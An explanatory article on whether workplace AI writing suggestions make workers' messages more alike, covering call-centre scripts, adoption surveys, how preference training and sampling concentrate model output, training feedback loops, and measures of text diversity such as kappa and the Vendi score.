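# How language models that suggest workers' wording make human communication more alike

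## How suggested wording enters conversations at work

Language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Employers have built them into the software that staff use to answer customers, patients and colleagues. The software suggests wording, which the worker can send, change or ignore. A suggestion long enough to serve as the whole message is called a draft. Because one model may supply suggestions to thousands of people, researchers have begun to ask whether those people's messages are becoming more alike. They call this growing similarity "convergence" or "homogenization".

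### One support chat

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) describes a language model that suggests wording to support agents at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat.

In the study's example, a customer named Alex opens a chat and describes a problem. The tool feeds the conversation to a language model and shows the agent two suggested replies. They contain phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which were associated with good outcomes in earlier chats. A link to the company's technical documentation may appear beside them. The agent can send one of the replies, reword it or type something else, and Alex sees only the message the agent sends. When Alex answers, the tool repeats the process with the longer conversation. It shows no suggestions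 on topics where the model had too little training data. The company stores the finished transcript and may later use it to train the next model.

### What a language model does

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of text, such as books, Wikipedia and other web pages. The training program gives the model the start of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually came next more probable. After billions of these adjustments, the parameters capture a great deal about which words go together. For example, "yellow" tends to occur near "banana", and an apology tends to follow a complaint.

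To write a reply, the model uses the conversation so far to compute the probability of each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. It does not retrieve finished sentences. The support tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The models of 2026 are far more capable, but most still produce text one word at a time.

A general model's training data includes little about any one company's customers, so the AI firm that built the support tool fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning it trained the model further on past support chats. Each chat had labels for its outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took. The firm gave extra weight to chats by top-performing agents.

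### Four forms of suggestion

Suggestions reach workers in different forms, and the form affects how easily a worker can say something else.

| Form | What appears | How the worker takes it up | What other wording costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply button | Two or three short, complete messages | One click | Typing a message from scratch |
| Sentence completion | The likely rest of a phrase, ahead of the cursor | One keystroke | Typing on |
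| Draft | A whole email or reply | Sending it, with or without edits | Reading and rewriting |
| Live prompt | A line on the screen during a phone call | Saying it aloud | Finding other words while the caller waits |

All four leave the worker free to refuse the suggestion, but that freedom is more useful in some than in others. It is probably greatest with a draft the worker has asked for, because the worker has already decided what the message should say and can cut or rewrite the text before sending it. An unrequested draft supplies content before the worker has decided what to say. With sentence completion, the worker still chooses the message's direction but is unlikely to think much about accepting a suggestion with one keystroke. Reply buttons leave little room for personal wording, since stopping to edit removes the convenience of the button. Live prompts are harder to rank, because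 an agent on the phone can always paraphrase but has only the length of a pause to do it. The support tool in Alex's chat falls between a reply button and a draft.

Time targets also put pressure on agents to accept suggestions. The software company let its agents ignore every suggestion, but it also measured their average handle time (how long they took to finish a chat) and paid bonuses for targets such as chats per hour. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that these bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay. If accepting a suggestion saves 20 seconds of typing, an agent who accepts ten finishes a 40-minute chat more than three minutes sooner. An agent who prefers other words takes longer and can earn less as a result. Agents do not all face the same pressure, because suggestions do not save everyone time. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that one group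 of customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba responded about 12% faster when they used generative AI, while another group responded about 9% more slowly.

### Scripts and stock replies before AI

Many of these workers already had little freedom to choose their words. The linguist Deborah Cameron studied seven British call centres in the late 1990s, including a telephone directory service, a rail booking line and a car insurer. Cameron (2000) explains in *Styling the worker* that some centres scripted every word for their operators, while others issued prompt sheets that set the order of the steps but left the wording open. Most also had rules about how to sound, when to murmur agreement and how to show sympathy. At the directory service, operators asked "which name please", "which town" and "which address", and repeated each answer back to the caller. They had 32 seconds for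 the whole exchange, compared with four minutes at the rail booking line.

Managers openly wanted this sameness. In its manual, the directory service justified its set phrases by saying that callers should have an experience that is "consistent every time they call". One centre told its operators that a new standard speech would improve service, but told their supervisors in a memo that it hoped the speech would shorten calls. Supervisors enforced the rules by secretly listening in and by scoring calls against checklists, one of which included whether the operator answered "with a smile". Some operators told Cameron that in practice they put the supervisor's requirements ahead of the customer's.

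The car insurer's guidelines, however, discouraged some repetition by warning operators against using the same acknowledgement throughout a call. Written rules also don't show what people said, and Cameron set aside the question of whether workers followed them. Woydack and Rampton (2016), in *Text trajectories in a multilingual call centre*, object that critics of scripts have rarely looked closely at how workers use them. Service talk was scripted outside Britain too. Mugford, in *Call centre service encounters*, describes agents in Mexico who keep to scripts and standard politeness routines with English-speaking callers.

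The counterpart in written support is the library of stock replies. An agent picks a ready-made paragraph from a menu, fills in the customer's name and sends it. Two agents who pick the same paragraph send nearly identical messages, even without a language model.

This history changes what counts as evidence of convergence. In a call centre that already used scripts or stock replies, the fair comparison is with scripted wording, and suggestions could in principle make messages more varied. Comparing suggestions with spontaneous speech would attribute to the model sameness that managers had already imposed. Doctors' messages to patients and emails between colleagues often had no script, so the better comparison is with what workers write on their own.

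A stock reply is identical for every customer, so a worker often has to adapt it. A language model composes wording for the case at hand, which leaves the worker less reason to change it. Models also suggest wording in conversations that no manager could have scripted in advance. The support chats that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, for example, lasted 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

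Suggested wording can also make workers at different companies sound alike, because it can come from the same outside supplier. Managers or hired consultants used to design a call centre's service style, so workers within each company could sound alike while the companies still sounded different from one another. The support tool came from an outside AI firm that had built on OpenAI's model. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Microsoft supplied the same assistant, Copilot, to 66 large firms.

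How far a few suppliers dominate is less certain, but employers seem to strongly influence which model their staff use. According to Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, 76% of employed users whose employer provides a subscription use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38% of those on free versions. Epoch AI could not tell whether employers or workers cause the difference.

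### How many workers use these tools

The closest official figure on the use of suggested wording at work comes from the US. According to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 32% of US workers in March 2026 had used AI on the job to write communications, documentation or instructions. Fewer had used it for customer support, and 55% had used it for at least one of the 11 tasks on the Bureau's list. These totals include occasional users. Of the 55%, seven in ten had used AI at work in the previous week, or roughly 39% of all workers.

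Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees in August 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. Writing and editing was the most common use in Gallup's second-quarter poll, at 51% of AI users, according to *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026). That works out to about 27% of all employees, not far from the Census Bureau's 32%.

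Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked more narrowly about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They found that 45% of US workers used it for their jobs in May 2026. They treat this figure as a lower bound because people may not think of automatic writing suggestions as AI, so a worker who taps reply buttons all day could honestly answer "no". Use also varied widely across occupations. About 80% of public relations specialists used generative AI at work, compared with 8% of receptionists and information clerks, although both jobs consist largely of communicating with people.

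Estimates of how many Europeans use AI at work depend heavily on who is counted. Among workers in 11 euro area countries, the share using AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to research by European Central Bank economists reported in the Cyprus Mail article *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Yanatma (2026), drawing on the European Union's statistical office, reports that only 15% of all people aged 16 to 74, including students and pensioners, used generative AI for work in 2025. Across European countries, that share ranged from 1.3% in Hungary to 35.4% in Norway.

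Counting firms instead of people lowers the numbers again. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms in late 2025 and early 2026. Those firms accounted for 41% of employment, because large firms are more likely to be among them. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 18% of firms had adopted AI in late 2025, while 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. The count of workers is more useful for studying convergence because individual workers send the messages.

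The Microsoft experiment recorded behaviour directly, whereas surveys rely on what workers remember and recognize. Between September 2023 and October 2024, the 66 firms enrolled 7,137 workers, and a random half received Copilot inside the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. In Outlook, Microsoft's email program, Copilot drafts emails from workers' typed instructions, summarizes long exchanges and flags messages that need an answer. Software logs showed how the workers spent their time over about six months.

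Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email, more than a quarter of a normal working week. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours. Many people with access rarely used it, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated the effect for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Regular users saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%, while replying to about as many email conversations as before. Among workers with access, average use ranged from 6% of weeks in the firm with the lowest uptake to 75% in the firm with the highest.

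Three of the four investigators worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the random assignment makes the time savings hard to dismiss. The experiment shows how much working time such a tool can affect, but not whether workers' emails became more alike. Dillon and colleagues did not observe the content of anyone's work, and a worker can save time by reading summaries without sending anything Copilot drafted. The experiment also took place when Copilot was new and the typical participant had only one close colleague with access.

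### From suggestion to shared error

For suggestions to make workers write more alike, the model must offer different workers similar wording in similar situations, and the workers must accept it or edit it so lightly that the phrasing survives. Even heavy use would not have this effect if each worker received different wording. When both conditions hold, workers' messages may become more alike than they were when workers used scripts and stock replies, or wrote freely where no script existed. Wording also involves judgments, such as how much to apologize or which remedy to recommend, so workers who accept the same sentence may adopt the same values and repeat the same mistake, even if they have never spoken to each other.

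## Why a model offers many workers similar wording

A model can suggest different wordings to different workers because it can choose among several likely ones. Suppose it is starting a reply to an annoyed customer and can choose only from "I'm sorry about the trouble" (probability 0.5), "Thanks for your patience" (0.3) and "Let me look into this" (0.2). Real models work word by word, but multiplying the words' probabilities gives the probability of the whole phrase, so this simplification is harmless. How similar two workers' suggestions are depends on how the software picks from the three phrasings and on how training and instructions set their probabilities.

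### Picking from the probabilities

Most chatbots use sampling, which draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Half of all agents would then see the apology, and two agents facing the same complaint would see matching phrases 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, which leaves the probabilities unchanged at 1 and makes likely words even more likely when it is lower. They can also use a cut-off called top-p to remove the least likely words.

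If the software always takes the top-ranked phrase instead, every agent sees the apology, and the match rate rises from 38% to 100% without any change to the model. A tool that shows two suggestions, like the one in Alex's chat, has a milder version of the problem if it always shows the two highest-ranked replies.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested real models under this rule. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", asked for one-word answers and repeated each prompt eight times. In a second run, Parikh set the temperature to 0, at which the software should pick the top-ranked word. WizardLM-2 had given some of the least conventional answers at the normal setting, but in this run it gave the most conventional answers of all. The test is weaker evidence about the big commercial assistants, because 47 of the 105 services ignored the setting.

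Next-word prediction alone does not explain why a model offers many workers similar wording. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that training favours frequent patterns and smooths over rare ones. But a model that copied human frequencies exactly, and then sampled from them, would be about as varied as the people who wrote its training text. Word frequency also fails to predict the models' most popular answers. In Parikh's test, the most popular answer was the one most common in ordinary text, out of all the answers given, in only 14 of the 96 categories. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Drawing answers by word frequency would have given the top answer in each category an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. Later stages of training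 must account for much of this gap.

### How preference training concentrates probability

After the first stage of training, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers and then use preference training. People or other models judge which answers are better, and a program learns from these comparisons to give answers a score, called the reward. Developers then train the model to make high-reward answers more probable.

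Maximising the reward alone would leave a model that repeats whatever scores best, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the original model's. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, set out the standard result for what perfect training under this penalty would produce:

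new(y) = old(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

Here y is a possible reply, old(y) is its probability in the original model, new(y) is its probability after training, and R(y) is its reward. exp is the exponential function, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Comparing two replies, a and b, removes Z:

new(a) / new(b) = old(a) / old(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

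Because β divides the difference in reward, a small β turns a slight difference in reward into a very large difference in probability. The table shows this for two phrasings that start out equally probable and whose rewards differ by 0.1.

| β | Probability of the better-rated phrasing, relative to the other | Its share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 times | 99.995% |

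GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that value the ratio exceeds 10 to the power 43. The other phrasing would effectively disappear, even though raters thought it nearly as good. Actual training stops short of the ideal solution, so the figure shows the direction of the pressure more than its result. A larger β weakens the pressure without removing its source. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the pressure comes from maximising reward and that the penalty only counteracts it.

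The same formula doesn't narrow the choice between two replies with equal rewards. The exponential equals 1, so their relative probabilities stay the same whatever the value of β. If raters didn't care which of the three openings an agent used, the probabilities would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people systematically favour familiar text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, using a base model, which is a model that has completed only the first stage of training. The answer that raters scored as more helpful tended to be the one to which the base model assigned a higher probability.

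*Verbalized Sampling* then works out what this bias does to the formula. Let the reward be a reply's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its old probability, where α measures how much raters favour the familiar. Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the second part into old(y) raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains old(y) once, so among replies of equal quality:

new(y) is proportional to old(y) to the power (1 + α/β)

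When α equals β, the power is 2, so training squares the old probabilities. The three openings' probabilities go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their total, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Two agents now see the same opening half the time, up from 38%. If α were four times β, the power would be 5 and the apology's probability would be 92%. A slight, widely shared taste for the usual phrase is enough to cause this, even if nobody dislikes the other two openings.

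### What comes before and after preference training

Preference training may matter less, compared with the stages before it, than the mathematics suggests. A few developers publish copies of their models from each stage of training, so researchers can see which stages narrow the answers. Parikh ran the one-word test on such copies of OLMo 3.1, an open model. The base model gave the answer most popular across the 105 models 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after training on example answers, and to 58% after preference training. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all, since base models only continue text. In Tülu 3, another open model, preference training moved answers slightly away from the popular ones.

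Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, go further and argue that the narrowness is already latent in base models. They asked three of these models to complete metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. With a bare prompt, Llama 3.1 compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put the words "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, 87% of its metaphors called time a river. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 called time a thief instead, in 85% and 76% of their metaphors.

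Preference training may contribute more to the resemblance between models than to one model's repetitiveness. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that it cut the distance in meaning between OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's answers by about a third.

The "Happy to help" result matters for workplace tools because an employer's software usually puts the same hidden instructions before every conversation. Four cheerful words were enough to make a model with varied output favour a few stock images. When Fortier and colleagues gave the models nature-themed examples, the metaphors also drifted towards mist, seeds and fog. A company prompt that asks for warmth and supplies sample replies could plausibly narrow every agent's suggestions in the same way. Companies with different prompts could end up sounding different from one another, even on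 the same model, while their own staff sound more alike.

Fine-tuning on the chats of a firm's best workers adds another shared influence. The support tool's makers gave those chats extra weight, so the phrases of a few people could reach everyone. An experiment by Fortier and colleagues suggests which phrases would spread most easily. They added a single metaphor for each topic to a small set of training examples. When the metaphor used an image the model already used often, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. Images the model rarely used still appeared in only 1% to 12%, and odd ones, such as time as a sandwich, did not catch on at all until the training set contained the same example five to seven times. A top agent's "Happy to help" would therefore spread readily, while a quirky expression would spread only if the agent used it often, which could easily happen over thousands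 of chats.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can raise or lower the variety of a model's output, depending on the model and the data. Training a general-purpose assistant on chats from a large and varied staff might make it use fewer stock phrases, but the extra weight on top performers' chats works against that.

### How alike the models' answers are

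The best-known evidence that models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, such as requests for slogans, stories or advice, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Among the 25 models they report in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

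Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Some shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and GPT-4o, from its rival OpenAI, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". A product description like this is close to the writing that office staff do.

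Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are less striking than they seem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores of unrelated answers, which are only about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues selected pairs of answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that the typical pair still scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller. Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers, and many people might compare time to a river too.

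*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) compared answers from 23 models with answers from several volunteers for each of 390 requests in 13 languages. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap in similarity between one model's answers and different people's answers. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

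Parikh's one-word test avoids the argument about embeddings because two answers either match or don't. It compares models' answers in 20 categories with the first answers that American students gave in an earlier study. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students'. Oak made up 95% of the trees that models named and 31% of those that students named. The students were a narrow group, from around 2004, and a broader population would probably have varied even more. Naming a tree is very different from writing to a customer, but the test shows that people's answers vary more than models' even when both know the same words.

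Qiu and colleagues tested 18 models and found that those from different developers "say similar things in different words". They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means that two models' answers are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than randomly paired answers. Overall meaning scored 0.91, overlap in actual words scored 0.34, and the way answers opened and closed scored only about 0.1. Different suppliers' models therefore differ most in the greetings and sign-offs that recur in every support chat.

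A comparison of open models released between 2024 and 2026 found that, on most measures that changed, each model had become more repetitive, while models from different developers had become less alike. The comparison covered only open models, and their sizes varied from year to year. If the trend holds for the tools employers buy, colleagues who use the same model will see increasingly similar phrases, while workers whose employers use different suppliers will share ideas more than phrases.

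Several things could explain why different models share ideas. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to similar designs, the same next-word training and overlapping tuning methods. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may also train on overlapping data, including text that other companies' models wrote.

### What keeps suggestions apart

All of these tests give every model the same request, which seldom happens at work. In support chats, no two customers describe a fault in quite the same way. A manager who asks a model for an email usually types some instructions first.

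In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced short stories in six steps, from a plan through a draft to two rounds of review and revision. Stories written entirely by AI were more alike than those written entirely by people. When a person wrote only the opening plan and AI did the rest, the stories became more varied and stayed so through all the later steps. Support work differs from fiction, but a customer's account of a problem or a worker's instructions may likewise bring human variety into the model's text. They would add most variety to the substance of a reply. An apology or a closing line depends little on the details of the case, so the model is more likely to use its usual wording there.

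Prompts can also recover variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking the model for several answers along with their probabilities raised variety in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this method no better than asking for a list of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread, but the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Much of the added variety was probably in the phrasing rather than the ideas.

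Asking models for something unusual can also make a new answer common. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 fruits instead of the usual 4, but 44% of the answers were durian. Changes to the sampling method, discussed later with other remedies, have had mixed results. Workers benefit from either change only if the tool's builder makes it, because an agent who sees two finished suggestions can't rewrite the prompt.

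### When suggestions become training data

The support company may train its next model on its stored chats, which can create a feedback loop. The model suggests a phrase, an agent sends it, and the transcript records it as the agent's own. If the chat goes well, or if the agent ranks among the best, the phrase counts for more in the next round of training. Top agents also came to follow the suggestions more closely over time, so the chats the firm valued most would contain more and more of the model's wording. Sourati and colleagues describe the same loop on a larger scale, in which people publish text written with AI and developers train new models on it.

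Suppose, as an extreme case, that each round of training squares the probabilities of the three openings and that agents send every suggestion unchanged. The apology rises from 50% to 66% after one round and 87% after two. After three, it reaches 98%, and "Let me look into this" has fallen from 20% to less than 0.1%.

Rare phrases can disappear even without such sharpening. If a phrase appears in 1% of chats and the firm retrains on a random 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none contains it, in which case the next model can't learn it from them. Researchers call the long-run result model collapse, which Fortier and colleagues summarise as models that learn repeatedly from model-written text gradually losing their rarest output until what they produce is uniform. A company with millions of chats would lose rare phrases by chance much more slowly, so the sharpening is probably the greater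 danger.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the worst results occur only when developers discard the human text. If developers keep the original human data and add each round's model-written text to it, the damage stays limited. Human text has a similar effect in the example. If half the training chats in every round come from agents who write without suggestions, and their habits don't change, the apology levels off at about 92% and "Let me look into this" at about 2%. Fresh human writing keeps variety from falling further but doesn't restore what was lost. Developers must also ensure that agents wrote it without suggestions, which becomes harder once most agents have the tool. It helps a little that the support tool offers no suggestions on topics where it lacks training data, because agents must write those replies themselves.

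Developers can also reverse the narrowing of a model's answers. Parikh compared two versions of DeepSeek's V3 that descend from the same base model. The earlier version had gone through one round of training on text from another DeepSeek model. It gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. The later version, which DeepSeek trained further with a new method, did so in 7.

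## How a loss of variety can be measured

The similarity scores described so far compared text that models wrote. Workers' messages are harder to compare, because workers edit or ignore suggestions and their messages also vary with customers' problems. Researchers have to decide which features to compare and how to score them, and then show that the suggestions caused any change in the score.

### What can converge

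Messages can become more alike in their words, sentence form, tone, content or recommended action, and one of these can change without the others. Suppose three agents answer customers whom a company has charged twice:

| Agent | Reply |
|---|---|
| Ana | "I'm so sorry about the double charge! I've refunded the second payment for you." |
| Ben | "I'm so sorry about the double charge! Please ask your bank to reverse the second payment." |
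| Carla | "Duplicate refunded. Allow five days." |

Ana and Ben write in the same style but offer different remedies, while Ana and Carla offer the same remedy in different styles. If a tool gave everyone Ana's opening, the agents' styles would become more alike, but they would still disagree about refunds. A tool that told everyone to give a refund, but left the writing to them, would remove that disagreement without changing their styles.

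*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) calls these two aspects content (what to say) and form (how to say it), and points out that they are not fully independent. People can easily express the same content in many forms, but they can hardly change the content without changing the form. Varied wording is therefore poor evidence of varied advice. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also found low agreement between measures of form and measures of content.

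Language models can make writing styles more alike while leaving content almost unchanged. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The rewritten texts varied 21% to 50% less in writing complexity. Yet 87% of the similarity scores between an original and its rewritten version were above 0.95, and four team members compared 20 pairs and rated almost all of them "very similar" in meaning. No one edited the models' output, so the experiment measures the effect of accepting every change.

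The prompt also affects which features become more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 1,375 student essays with AI-revised versions on five structural features. Two of the three prompts made the essays more alike on three features, including depth of argument, while the third did so on only two.

### Counting words, phrases and patterns

The simplest measure of vocabulary range is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "Happy to help, happy to help" has three different words out of six, so it scores 0.5. Longer texts score lower because common words recur. To avoid this, researchers can calculate the ratio inside a window of fixed length, slide the window along the text and average the results. The average still can't show whether people are writing more alike, because every worker could be using the same wide vocabulary.

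In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found this difference in 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, but phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021, before returning to their historical level in 2026. In 2024, researchers could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which of the two measures they used.

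Counting the word sequences that texts share measures that kind of repetition directly. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes a self-repetition score based on how many other texts contain each four-word sequence in a text. The counts for each text are added up, the logarithm of that sum plus 1 is taken, and the results are averaged over all texts. The score works well for stock phrases but misses paraphrases. For example, "I've refunded the second payment" and "I've sent the duplicate charge back" have no four-word sequence in common. The score also counts product names and legal notices, which agents may have to repeat.

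Compression is a faster way to find repetition. A researcher joins all the messages into one file and shrinks it with a program such as gzip, which replaces repeated strings with short references. Dividing the original size by the compressed size gives a ratio that rises with repetition. If the researcher first replaces each word with its part of speech, such as "noun" or "verb", the ratio also reflects repeated sentence patterns. In a comparison of news summaries, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that this version revealed the most differences between people's and models' writing.

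Compression ratios don't measure meaning or distinguish an agent who repeats one phrase from ten agents who share it. Gzip also searches only about the previous 32,000 characters for repetition, so the order of the messages in a large file affects the result. The length of the text affects it too. Full news articles had a ratio of 2.62, compared with 2.37 for just their first three sentences.

Another approach gives each text a score for its style and measures how widely the scores spread. Sourati and colleagues used five features. Four describe vocabulary, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated the variance across texts for each month. Variance measures variety better than the average does, because a tool that made everyone's sentences three words longer would raise average sentence length without making people more alike. However, two texts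 can have the same score without sharing a word. Several of the five features also depend on length, so a rule that made all messages about equally long could reduce the variance by itself.

### Scoring meaning and advice

To compare meaning, researchers usually turn each message into an embedding and average the cosine similarity of all pairs. A rise in the average can mean that the messages have become more alike in subject, style or both, and the average doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how the messages are grouped. If four replies are placed on a line from 0 (a full apology) to 1 (no apology), with two at each end, the average distance between pairs is 0.67. If one reply then moves from 0 to 0.5, there are three kinds of reply instead of two, yet the average distance falls to 0.58. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) gives a similar case, in which several standard measures fall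 when they should rise.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures of this type in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built datasets that varied only one property at a time: the number of groups of items, how evenly the items were spread across the groups, or how different the groups were. Average pairwise distance was the most widely used measure, but several others did better on all three tests. The best overall, Graph Entropy, is calculated from a network that links the texts. The benchmark used simulated data and Wikipedia topics, so the ranking might not hold for thousands of nearly identical support replies.

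For recommended actions, a better method is to label each reply, for example as "refund" or "replacement", and compare the labels. Two agents will sometimes choose the same action by chance, and Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two agents answer the same 100 complaints, and each recommends a refund in 80 and a replacement in 20. They would be expected to agree on 68 cases by chance (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If they agree on 74, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.19. If suggestions raise agreement to 90 cases while each agent's totals stay the same, kappa rises to 0.69.

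Kappa can also be low when convergence is extreme. If suggestions led both agents to recommend refunds in 95 of 100 cases, and they made their five exceptions for different customers, they would still agree on 90 cases. But chance agreement would now be 90.5%, so kappa would be slightly below zero. Researchers should therefore also report the raw agreement and the share of each action. They also need both agents to answer the same cases, usually test cases, because a real customer typically reaches only one agent. Agreement can be desirable, too. If a refund is the correct remedy, a rise in kappa may mean that the agents are making fewer mistakes.

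### The effective number of wordings

When messages fall into clear groups, the effective number of wordings summarizes their variety in a single figure. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the groups' squared shares. If agents writing without suggestions use the three openings from the earlier example in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squares add up to 0.38 and the effective number is about 2.63. This means the agents' openings are as varied as 2.63 equally common ones would be.

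Suppose a tool always suggests the apology and 38% of messages adopt it, which was the average adherence in the support company's chats. (The sum of squares is also 0.38, but only by coincidence.) The other 62% of messages split as before, with the apology's share at 0.5, so its new overall share is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.69.

| Opening | Own wording | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry about the trouble" | 0.50 | 0.690 |
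| "Thanks for your patience" | 0.30 | 0.186 |
| "Let me look into this" | 0.20 | 0.124 |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.38 | 0.526 |
| Effective number of wordings | 2.63 | 1.90 |

The agents lose more than a quarter of their variety even though they ignore most suggestions. The loss depends on what the tool suggests. If it drew the three openings at random in the agents' own proportions, the effective number would stay at 2.63 at any level of adherence. If it always suggested a fourth opening that no agent had used before, 38% adherence would raise the effective number to 3.44, and the number would fall below 2.63 only if adherence exceeded about 55%. A study of a tool's first weeks could therefore find more variety, even if the new phrase later crowds out the others.

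Schaeffer and colleagues recommend reading an effective number together with the share of the most common answer. If messages are split equally between two openings, the effective number is 2. If one opening accounts for 70% of messages and 30 others for 1% each, the effective number is almost the same, 2.03, but customers would notice the repetition far more.

Studies also use different formulas. Schaeffer and colleagues use the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which gives rare wordings more weight. That formula gives 2.80 for the agents' original shares instead of 2.63, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the researchers calculated them the same way. Both formulas require researchers to decide which messages count as the same wording, and both ignore how different the wordings are. "Sorry about the trouble" and "I'm sorry about the trouble" could count as two wordings,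 just as an apology and a refusal would.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (2022) avoids sorting messages into groups. For n texts, it uses a table, or matrix, that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1s on the diagonal because each text is identical to itself. Dividing every entry by n produces a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1. Eigenvalues are numbers that show, in this case, how far the texts spread in separate directions. If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. If no two texts have anything in common, all n eigenvalues are equal. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

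Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Here λ stands for each eigenvalue, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result ranges from 1, when all texts are identical, to n. The effective number is a special case. If similarity is 1 for messages with the same opening and 0 for all others, the eigenvalues are the openings' shares, and the Vendi score for the agents' own wording is again 2.80. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to other effective numbers, including the one based on squared shares.

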